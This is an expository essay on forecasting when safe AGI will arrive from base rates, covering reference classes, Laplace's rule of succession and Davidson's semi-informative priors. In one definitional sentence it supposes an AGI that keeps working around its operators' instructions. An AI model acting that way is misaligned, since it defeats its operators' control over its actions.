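# Base rates for safe AGI: what past attempts and subgoals say about timelines

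## What a base rate is and what is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. A system would qualify if it could do the desk work of an accountant, a translator, a chemist and nearly everyone else for no more than their wages. AGI has been a central aim of AI research since the field began. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* dates that beginning to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades.

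Some forecasters look at what current systems can do and what they still lack, while others look at how often comparable past efforts succeeded and how long they took. The set of comparable cases is called a reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, those cases succeeded. If publishers released 200 novels last year and 10 of them sold more than 15,000 copies, the 200 novels are a reference class and 5 percent is the base rate for selling that many.

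### The milestone and its date

A milestone is a stated achievement whose date someone wants to forecast, such as the first crewed landing on Mars. AGI is hard to state as a milestone because the field has no generally accepted test for it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser found that researchers disagree widely about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came several years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, is still waiting for a system that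 learns better than people do from far less reading.

Other definitions include a scoring scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, weights them equally, and scores GPT-4 (2023) at 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) at 57 percent.

The wording of a milestone can move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labor, which sounds like almost the same milestone, the even-odds date was 69 years later, in 2116.

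Safe AGI is AGI that does what its operators intend, and neither building nor using it causes a catastrophe. A system that could do any office job but kept working around its operators' instructions would be AGI but not safe AGI. Because unsafe AGI may come first, safe AGI needs its own forecast.

A subgoal is an intermediate achievement that people think is necessary for a milestone or take as a sign of progress toward it. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it, is a subgoal on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, and no system can reach 100 percent on the scale without it.

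A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a milestone. Davidson estimated that a reasonable timeline for AGI at the start of 2021 would have put 8 percent probability on its arrival by the end of 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. The remaining 80 percent covers all later dates and the possibility that AGI never comes. Forecasters who give a single year often leave out that last possibility.

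### The curriculum team

The standard illustration of forecasting from base rates is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a textbook, which he tells most fully in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making. To write the textbook, he put together a team of experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After a year of Friday meetings, the team had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had run a few trial lessons.

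Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Next he asked Fox whether he knew of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and how they had fared from the same stage on. Fox knew of quite a few. About 40 percent had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared with them, Fox rated it slightly below average.

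The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight years to finish, and no school ever used it. By the time it was done, Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm.

Eight years falls within Fox's range, but Kahneman calls the accuracy a fluke and grants that an informal survey of one man's memory falls short of scientific standards. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (Kahneman, 2007), he added that he had told the story so many times that he could not be sure whether he remembered the event or the story. Fox's first estimate is more important than the accuracy of his range. Before anyone prompted him to consider the other teams, he wrote down about two years, even though he knew their whole record.

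*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes an experiment that gives better evidence that people neglect such records. Researchers asked new college students to predict how they would perform compared with others in their major, and on average the students expected to do better than 84 percent of them. A second group knew the same facts about entrance scores as the first, but was asked about their own and their peers' scores before predicting. This group's predictions were 20 percent lower, though still too high.

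### Inside view and outside view

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named the two ways of answering the question about the textbook. A forecaster who takes the inside view judges a project by its own plan, such as the number of chapters and the weeks needed for each, while one who takes the outside view judges it by what happened to similar projects.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why the inside view tends to give dates that are too early. A building goes up on time only if no materials arrive late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people are bad at combining many small risks intuitively. Padding the schedule rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their original estimate. The curriculum team's problems included divorces, illnesses and friction with the bureaucracy.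 The outside view accounts for such problems without anyone having to foresee them, because the time other teams took already reflects similar problems.

Turning the outside view into a procedure takes three steps, as Flyvbjerg sets them out under the name of reference class forecasting:

1. Identify a reference class of past, similar projects. It has to be broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
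2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the present project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

In the textbook story, Fox took the first step when he thought of other teams that had written a curriculum from scratch. He took the second when he gave their 40 percent failure rate and seven-to-ten-year completion time. He took the third when he judged his own team slightly below average, which made the forecast a little worse than for the class as a whole.

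The first step, choosing a reference class, causes the most argument. A new novel can be grouped with the author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general, and each class has its own sales figures. In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, cost forecasts missed by an average of 44.7 percent for rail and 20.4 percent for roads, so a planner who puts a project in the wrong class can misjudge the expected error by a factor of two. There is a longer dispute about which class AGI belongs to.

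AGI may not belong to any reference class. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions had little or no base-rate data, such as when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. A forecaster facing such a question has to rely on the particulars of the case. Flyvbjerg, who favors the outside view much more strongly, concedes that it may miss unprecedented outcomes and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and both limitations largely apply to AGI.

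Davidson tries to get around this by accepting looser analogies and using several reference classes at once. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since learned only three things each year: how many researchers there are, how much computing power they use, and that AGI does not yet exist. The report then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. The person could still reason that well-funded sciences often reach ambitious goals within decades, and that inventions that transform society are very rare. Knowledge of what AI systems can do and which problems remain belongs to the inside view. Davidson treats the isolated person's answer as a starting point, which inside-view evidence can then raise or lower.

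### How many succeed, and how long they take

Kahneman calls both of Fox's figures, the 40 percent and the seven to ten years, the base rate of the class. The 40 percent is the share of teams that failed to finish, so six in ten succeeded. The seven to ten years is how long it took only the teams that finished.

Suppose Fox had exactly ten teams in mind. One finished in the seventh year, two in the eighth, two in the ninth and one in the tenth. The other four never finished.

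| Year | Teams finishing | Share finished so far | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| 8 | 2 | 30% | 2 in 9 (22%) |
| 9 | 2 | 50% | 2 in 7 (29%) |
| 10 | 1 | 60% | 1 in 5 (20%) |
| 11 onward | 0 | 60% | 0% |

A forecaster who interviews only the six teams that finished will find an average wait of eight and a half years. Three of the six finished by the end of year eight, so the forecaster will give a new team a 50 percent chance of finishing by then. The correct figure is 30 percent, because the count should include the four teams that gave up. If only two of the ten teams had finished, one in year eight and one in year nine, the average wait would still be eight and a half years, but the chance of ever finishing would drop from 60 percent to 20 percent. A forecaster who knows only the success proportion can't say when a team is likely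 to finish. The timeline in the third column of the table requires both the success proportion and the wait.

The last column gives the hazard rate, which is the chance of success in the next period given no success so far. At the start of year eight, nine teams have no book and two of them finish that year, so the rate is 2 in 9. After year ten the rate is zero, because the only teams left are the four that never finish. Before then, an outsider may be unable to tell those four from the teams that are only slow.

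Fox could count failures because a team that gives up stops meeting. Research fields rarely disband, so a problem that has been open for a century counts as a failure only until someone solves it, and the proportion of such goals that have succeeded depends on the year of the count.

AGI forecasters often count trials instead of projects. A trial is one unit of effort that could have succeeded, such as a year of research or a 1 percent rise in computing power. Davidson counts calendar years from the end of 1956, which gives 64 failed trials by the end of 2020. The simplest rule for turning that record into a probability gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021, though Davidson rejects the rule as a poor fit for AGI.

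The count also depends on the start date, which is unclear even in the textbook story. Kahneman says he asked how much longer the other teams had taken, so Fox's seven to ten years would come on top of the year already spent. But he also says that nobody wanted to put in "six more years", which fits a count from the first day. The difference is a year for the textbook but could be decades for AGI, since one forecaster might start at 1956 and another much earlier or later.

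### From textbooks to AGI

Other curriculum teams were an obvious comparison for Kahneman's team, and nobody in the room disputed it. AGI has no comparison that obvious, so a forecaster has to decide which past cases count. The forecaster also has to decide how those cases' success rates should enter the estimate, given that the AGI effort has already run for decades and reached some of its subgoals.

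It is also unclear whether forecasts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The curriculum team was far too optimistic, and Flyvbjerg finds the same bias among transport planners. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has moved his AGI forecast closer. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language article on his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that he long put AGI at least five to ten years away, cut that to three to five early in 2026, and by October expected it within two to three. A looser definition does not seem to explain the change, since Hassabis wants an AI that could work out what Einstein published in 1905 knowing only the science from before 1901. If his latest estimate is right, his earlier ones put AGI too far away.

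## Choosing the class of past cases

Most cases, like the new novel, fit several classes with different base rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it in *The Logic of Chance*. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so it is unclear which rate his doctor should use when deciding whether to send him there.

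Both figures can be true, but together they don't give the doctor an answer. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 tuberculosis patients have moved to Madeira, and 50 people belong to both groups. Those 50 could all be among the 100 English people who did well, or all among the 100 patients who did badly. The doctor needs to count outcomes among English patients. Someone could then ask about English patients of Smith's age, or with his job, and so on until the class contains only Smith, who hasn't gone yet and so has no outcome to count.

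Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His rule gives no answer for Smith if nobody has counted the English patients, and many philosophers have followed him in thinking that nothing can be inferred in such a case. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a forecaster can often still draw a useful conclusion if the figures for both larger classes are accurate. AGI forecasters rarely have accurate figures for both classes.

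Alan Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" (2007) that versions of the problem arise in all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. Someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the world should constrain that belief. Devanesan (2023) makes this point about medicine in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor can call a patient's 70 percent chance of recovery a degree of belief, but it still matters which other patients the doctor had in mind.

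Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who predicts many cases at once, as an insurer does, but can't solve it for any individual case. The arrival of AGI is an individual case, so by their argument these tools can't solve the problem for AGI timelines.

### A programmer who said he was nearly finished

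In 2012 a user of the forum LessWrong called FinalState said he was in the final stages of building an AGI. Users discussed his claim in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AI.

When someone asked how likely it was that FinalState had a working AGI, one commenter said 0 percent, since FinalState apparently hadn't finished it, and gave him a 2 percent chance of finishing within a year. The 2 percent came from the rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of success from past failures, which Davidson rejects for AGI. The commenter assumed about fifty failures in similar or better circumstances, for which the rule gives 1 in 52.

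A second commenter asked why FinalState belonged in such a promising class. This commenter conservatively estimated that tens each of academic research programs, PhD dissertations and business ventures, and hundreds each of hobby projects and undergraduate term projects, had attempted something like AGI, and all had failed. The first commenter objected that most academic projects, especially the undergraduate ones, had aimed at narrower kinds of AI. The second agreed, but had already divided the counts by about ten to allow for that.

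If "tens" means 30 and "hundreds" means 300, the rule of succession gives these chances:

| Class | Failures | Chance for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Lone programmers who announce an AGI on LessWrong, if FinalState was the first | 0 | 1 in 2 (50%) |
| People who say they are close | 50 | 1 in 52 (1.9%) |
| Serious projects (research programs, dissertations and businesses) | 90 | 1 in 92 (1.1%) |
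| Hobby projects | 300 | 1 in 302 (0.3%) |
| Serious, hobby and term projects together | 690 | 1 in 692 (0.1%) |

Nobody in any of these classes had succeeded, so the estimate depends only on how many failures each class contains. Hobbyists have a lower estimate than professionals in the table because there are more of them, not because they lack money and colleagues. Anyone can get a high estimate by describing the project so narrowly that nothing like it has failed before.

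The commenters also gave much lower figures. After rereading FinalState's post, the first commenter realized that FinalState had no academic backing and cut the estimate by two or three orders of magnitude, to between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticizing, thought 2 percent was too high by maybe five orders of magnitude, which would make the chance about 1 in 5 million. He said that when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat was the first person to try building anything self-improving, he would have given odds like 2 percent that Lenat's early program EURISKO would destroy the world. So Yudkowsky seems to have treated finishing an AGI and ending the world as nearly the same event.

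Counting failures can't produce a figure like 1 in 5 million, because nobody has a record of 5 million failed AGI projects. An estimate that low has to rest on a view of what one person working alone can do, which is inside-view evidence. That evidence may well be good, but the class of past attempts then contributes very little to the estimate.

Another commenter objected to the rule itself, because it starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Before anyone has failed, it therefore gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such claims come true, which seems far too generous to people who announce an AGI. The first commenter conceded this but asked where a better starting point would come from. The reply was to look at other feats that seemed as hard and as confusing as AGI, and to ask how many people had wrongly said they were close for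 each one who was right. This would be an improvement, but it requires choosing a second reference class to correct the first.

People disagreed even about what "random person on the Internet" meant. One participant accepted a chance of about 1 in 10 million for an internet user who was interested in AGI and willing to work at it. For a person picked at random from everyone online, they gave at most 1 in 10 billion over the next decade. Another reader took the phrase to mean that at least one odd stranger somewhere would succeed, and found such a low number ridiculous.

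That last reading is the most relevant to an AGI timeline, because the date depends on when the first project succeeds. A small chance for each project can add up to a large chance for the field. If 10,000 hobbyists each have an independent 1 in 10 million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 1,000. The first commenter's assumptions lead to a much less plausible result. After fifty failures, the rule of succession gives roughly even odds that at least one of the next fifty people like FinalState will build an AGI.

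FinalState didn't finish within the year. This barely helps decide who was right, because failure was likely whether the chance of success was 2 percent or 1 in 5 million.

### The argument for trusting the record

Some forecasters would pick a sensible class, take its base rate and adjust it very little. Laid out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. People who forecast from a plan tend to be too optimistic, and a more detailed plan makes them more so.
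2. People who forecast from the record of similar cases avoid most of this error.
3. Warning people about the error doesn't cure it, because they find reasons why their own case is an exception.
4. People who forecast AGI are prone to the same error, and they get less feedback than people who forecast everyday tasks.
5. AGI has a class of past cases that is as informative about it as a student's old essays are about the next one.
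6. So a forecaster should start from the base rate of that class and distrust arguments for moving far from it.

The evidence on everyday tasks is good. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes two of the experiments, although he rejects the conclusion. In one, researchers asked people to plan where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a group who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other, Japanese students expected to hand in their essays ten days early but handed them in one day early. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students correctly recalled finishing one day before the deadline, but they hadn't used this to make their predictions.

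The step about exceptions comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He thought people like the inside view because it lets them show off what they know, and he compared their excuses for using it to the claim that the old rules no longer applied to the dotcom economy. He told readers to expect similar excuses about AI and to keep "an open mind, but a wary open mind."

It is less clear whether any of this carries over from shopping to world events. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting politics and foreign affairs. Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Tetlock's book, wasn't surprised that the experts did badly, since he thought their incentives were dreadful, but he suspected that the winning models might have been built in hindsight. If they were built beforehand,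 Tetlock's result is probably the best support the argument has outside everyday tasks, though it still concerns kinds of events that had happened many times before.

Most of the disagreement is about whether AGI has an informative class at all.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky has long denied that AGI has a suitable class of past cases. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky, 2005), he argued that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from a single distribution, and that AI has none. He said people offer analogies instead, and tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson (2005) replied under the same subject line that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict standard. He suggested using the class of predicted events that somebody had said were unlike anything before, which would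 include Yudkowsky's own claim.

By 2010 Yudkowsky was calling this kind of exchange "reference class tennis," in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. The subject was an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. A LessWrong user called taw classed belief in it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had never come true. Hanson classed the explosion with the great accelerations of growth, of which he counted perhaps four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Human hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years, farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson projected from this series that the next economy would double every one to two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would use the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution,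 and conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

Each class gives a different forecast, and we can't tell from the past which one is right. After the event, people will be able to say that it resembled whichever class fit. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the homework case, where the new essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. Farming differs from self-improving AI in many ways, so he sees no reason to expect the pattern to carry over.

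He also objected that people used the phrase "outside view" to end the discussion, as if it were vain to go on and talk about how AI works. The homework experiments justify ending the discussion early when the cases are very alike, but they don't show that four episodes in the history of life are enough to justify it.

Hanson thought this was unfair. He had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, and his case had never rested on the growth series alone. He saw inside and outside views as a matter of degree. An outside view relies on surface features whose usefulness is widely known, while an inside view relies on deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He argued that Yudkowsky was also using abstractions, "intelligence" and "self-improving," and should say what they leave out and how well other people have done with them. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson didn't usually try to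 stop the conversation, but still thought the growth series looked weak once someone listed the events without the labels.

Another commenter gave a harder reply, arguing that if there is too little data to choose a class, there is probably too little to reason in any other way, and that smart people who predict the future from detailed arguments have a terrible record. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, since he offers only weak and vague predictions from causal reasoning and gives no dates. In 2005 he had said that anyone who tried to put a number on the date of AI was "just... plain... screwed." If so, base rates are no worse off than any other way of making a timeline. A forecaster who still needs a date can't use the lack of data to favor a detailed model over a base rate, but it is a good reason to give a very wide range.

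### What people mean by "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once urged people to use the outside view far more, but changed his mind after noticing how many things they meant by the phrase. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists several besides reference classes, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to expert surveys, correcting for a suspected bias and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines is on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of the phrase involved a reference class.

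Kokotajlo's main complaint is that experiments support reference classes for some kinds of forecast, and people then use the same name to lend credibility to methods that those experiments never tested. For example, a forecaster who thinks AI enthusiasts expect AGI too soon might add ten years to their estimate. This may be reasonable, but the ten years come from intuition, and the forecaster may have ignored biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo wants people to say "bias correction" or "trend extrapolation" when that is what they are doing. He would keep "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and call anything looser an analogy. He doesn't object to reference classes themselves, and he mentions Davidson's work on AGI as a real use of them, with a dataset.

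Two later reviewers of the post disagreed with parts of it. One found the distinction useful and thought that banning the phrase went much too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody gives up those words. This reviewer remembered the slogan "taboo outside view" mostly making conversations worse. The other agreed that the phrase had made Hanson's argument from farming and industry sound stronger than it was, but still used it to distinguish pattern-based reasoning from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder version of the advice very sensible but stood by his own. He thought they really disagreed about how the slogan worked in practice, and other people had told him that it helped.

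His stricter standard matters more for AGI than the choice of words. Under it, most comparisons people make with AGI are analogies. They can still inform a forecast, but the success of reference classes with essays and shopping is weak evidence of how far to trust them.

### Testing a class

Before relying on a proposed class, a forecaster should first check whether the same causes were at work in the past cases as in the new one. An undergraduate term project ends when the term does, so its failure is weak evidence about a company that can keep going for ten years. A workable standard, from Yudkowsky's barrel, is that the new case should differ from the past ones no more than they differ from each other.

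The record also has to include failures. Karnofsky warns that people judging an organization's prospects tend to compare it with organizations whose achievements they have heard of, which are mostly the effective ones. This makes success look too common. Nobody in the 2012 discussion knew of any success at AGI, but leaving out failures still makes the estimated chance too high. If 3,000 hobbyists had quietly given up instead of 300, the chance in the table would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 percent.

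Some failures can't appear in a record because nobody would be left to write it. In the same 2012 discussion, a commenter imagined a family that had lived in Washington, D.C., for fifty years without seeing a nuclear attack on the city. The family would probably have died in an attack, so it can learn little about the risk from its own experience. Anyone who uses the absence of past disasters to argue that AGI will be safe has to allow for the same effect.

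A class also needs enough cases, and the number needed depends on how rare success might be. If the true success rate were 6 percent, all fifty of fifty attempts would fail about one time in twenty. So fifty failures are fairly good evidence against a rate above 6 percent, but they can't distinguish 1 percent from 1 in a million. Four failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly one half.

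The forecaster should write down the rule for including cases before looking up how they turned out. When taw proposed "beliefs in coming of a new world," everyone already knew of many such beliefs that had failed. A rule such as "every prediction in a major newspaper before 1900 that an invention would transform daily life" would include failed predictions, but also some about railways and electricity that came true. Fox's list of curriculum teams largely follows this advice, because he picked the teams by their task, whatever the result.

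Finally, a small change in how the class is defined should not change the estimate much. FinalState's chances were 1.9 percent when he was classed as someone who says he is close to AGI, but 0.3 percent when he was classed as a hobbyist, and he was both. Even people who agree on the set of cases can draw different conclusions from it. When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether aliens would be peaceful, Hanson took earlier contacts as the obvious guide. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't extrapolate the trend in those contacts, which had grown more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens.

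These tests often conflict, since closer similarity usually means fewer cases. A student's past essays can pass every test. Hanson's growth series has too few cases, and a count of everyone who ever tried to build an AGI fails the similarity test. When no class passes every test, the forecaster can make an estimate from each of several classes and report the whole range, along with how much of it comes from counted cases and how much from judgment.

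## Turning years without success into a probability

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had worked for 64 years without building AGI. Dividing successes by attempts is a poor way to turn that record into a probability, because every invention has only failures until it first works, and the method would have ruled out all of them. For AGI, it gives 0 out of 64, or no chance of success in 2021.

### Laplace's rule of succession

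A better method is the rule of succession, which produced FinalState's 2 percent. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to estimate the chance of another sunrise for someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the n days so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that before the first day all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4 in 5.

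When the record consists of n failures, the same rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds. This can be derived without calculus by imagining darts thrown at random at a line one meter long. Let p be the first dart's distance from the left end, in meters. Each later dart counts as a success if it lands to the left of the first, which happens with chance p. As Laplace assumed, p was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If n later throws have failed, the first dart is the leftmost of n + 1 darts. The next throw succeeds only if it lands to the left of them all, which would make it the leftmost of n + 2. Each of the n + 2 darts is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance is 1/(n + 2).

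Davidson explains the 2 as a pair of virtual observations, one success and one failure, that the forecaster pretends to have seen before the real trials began. After 64 failed years, one of the 66 real and virtual observations is a success, which gives the probability of 1 in 66 for 2021.

The chance of failure over a longer period is the product of the chances of failing in each year. The chance of no AGI from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, leaving 65/81, or about 80 percent. Laplace's rule therefore gives AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

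### Two faults in the rule

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that anyone who used the rule at the Dartmouth conference, with no failures yet to count, would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. They would have given a 1 in 65 chance of 64 years passing without AGI, which is what happened.

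People in 1956 already knew that very ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule leaves out this knowledge, so the record of failures becomes the only reason for doubt. Davidson compares this to seeing that a building has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for one more. Even before it was built, anyone could have expected it to last much longer than that, because most buildings do.

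The second fault is that the early forecasts depend on how long a trial is assumed to last, even when the facts about AI research are the same. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83 percent if a trial lasts two years, which gives five trials, and 99 percent if a trial lasts a month, which gives 120.

This fault has little effect on the forecast for 2036. As of the end of 2020, the probability is 19.5 percent with two-year trials, 19.8 percent with yearly trials and 20.0 percent with monthly trials. The figures are close because, after so many failures, the two virtual observations barely affect the result. But both faults arise because the rule gives even odds to the first trial, however long it lasts.

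### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method and lets the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace's rule, as applied to AI, had fixed.

The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, which Davidson writes as 1/N. Laplace's N is 2, while Davidson prefers an N between 100 and 1,000 for yearly trials. His best guess is 300, based on comparisons with other technologies and with open problems in mathematics. A first-trial probability of 1/300 leads to a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's summary gives this 4 percent, rather than 1/300, as his best guess.

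The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting figure. The forecaster now pretends to have seen v successes in vN observations. The share of successes is 1/N whatever v is, but a larger v means a longer pretend record, which real failures take longer to outweigh. After n real failures there are v successes in vN + n observations. Dividing top and bottom by v gives the hazard rate:

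hazard rate = 1/(N + n/v)

Davidson chooses v by asking how far a reasonable person would change their mind after repeated failures. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and 100 trials then fail. With v = 0.1, the hazard rate drops to 1 in 1,100. That is an overreaction, because a project with a steady 1 in 100 chance would fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time. With v = 10, the rate drops only to 1 in 110, which would be reasonable for someone who had many close precedents to go on, but AGI has none. With v = 1, it halves to 1 in 200. Davidson mostly uses 1 but also considers 0.5 plausible. With N = 300, changing v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

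The other two inputs are the start time for counting failures and the definition of a trial.

With v = 1, the sum for several trials is simple. The chance that the next trial fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance that the one after it also fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. The terms cancel as they did for Laplace, leaving this formula for at least one success in the next m trials:

chance of success = m/(N + n + m − 1)

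For Davidson's preferred case, N is 300, n is 64 and m is 16. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16/379, or 4.2 percent. Putting N = 2 into the same formula gives Laplace's 16/81.

Choosing N also fixes the second fault, as long as the forecaster chooses it together with the length of a trial. Suppose a 10 percent chance of success in the first twenty years seems right. That requires N = 181 with yearly trials or N = 2,161 with monthly trials, and both give a 5.3 percent chance for the first ten years.

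The table uses yearly trials, a 1956 start and v = 1. The last two columns assume that no one had built AGI by the beginning of the period.

| First-trial probability | First ten years | 2021 to 2036 | 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

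The years without success change the estimates in the top rows much more than those in the bottom rows. Someone who expected even odds in 1957 should have cut their annual hazard rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66 after 64 years without success. A skeptic who began at 1 in 1,000 should now be at 1 in 1,064, so their low forecast comes almost entirely from what they thought before research began.

### The estimate at the end of 2026

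The last column of the table assumes that AGI has not yet been built, which Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman would dispute. On that assumption, there have been 70 failures and ten years remain, so with N = 300 the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6 percent.

Most of the drop from 4.2 percent comes from the deadline getting closer. Over a fixed period of sixteen years, the estimate hardly changes, from 4.22 to 4.16 percent. The date by which AGI has even odds of arriving changes much more. With v = 1, the forecast reaches even odds after another N + n − 1 years. That was 363 years at the end of 2020 and is 369 now, so six years without success have moved the date back twelve years, from 2383 to 2395.

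In the same period, AI got much better. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the AGI scale that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, and Demis Hassabis cut his forecast to two or three years. None of this affects the calculation, which counts each year without success as one failure regardless of how much AI improved.

Davidson grants that some people will consider such evidence the most important. In 2021 he thought it would lower the estimate for the next few years, because AI systems were then far from AGI. He calculated that ruling out AGI through 2025 would cut his overall estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. With current systems, such evidence would more likely raise the estimate. A forecaster who updates only on the number of failures will therefore lower the estimate when there are good reasons to raise it.

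### When to start counting

People had wanted to automate thinking long before 1956. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols around 1650, and engineers built the first digital computer in 1945. Davidson suggests 2000 as a possible later start, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thinks a human brain might use. On this view, failure before then was so likely that we learn little from it.

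A later start date leaves fewer failures to count, which raises the estimate. Under Laplace's rule, starting in 1800 gives 7 percent by 2036, and starting in 2000 gives 43 percent. With N = 300, the same dates give only 3.0 and 4.8 percent. The start date matters only when the number of failures is large compared with N, so it matters most to people who expected AGI to be fairly easy.

The skeptical argument from a very early start treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, this gives about 7,000 failed years and a chance of AGI by 2036 of around 0.2 percent, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson reweights the years before 1956 in three ways, by world population, by economic growth and by technological progress. This reduces the 7,000 years to between 139 and 220 trials, and N = 300 then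 gives about 3 percent. Even Laplace's first-trial probability of 1 in 2 gives 5 to 7 percent.

Davidson argues that past failures alone can lower the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 only to about 5 percent. Anyone who thinks the long history of failure makes AGI much less likely than that needs a separate reason to believe AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Counting research and computing power

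A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because he doesn't know, even roughly, how much research AGI needs. Under this definition, going from 1,000 to 1,010 researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as going from 100,000 to 101,000.

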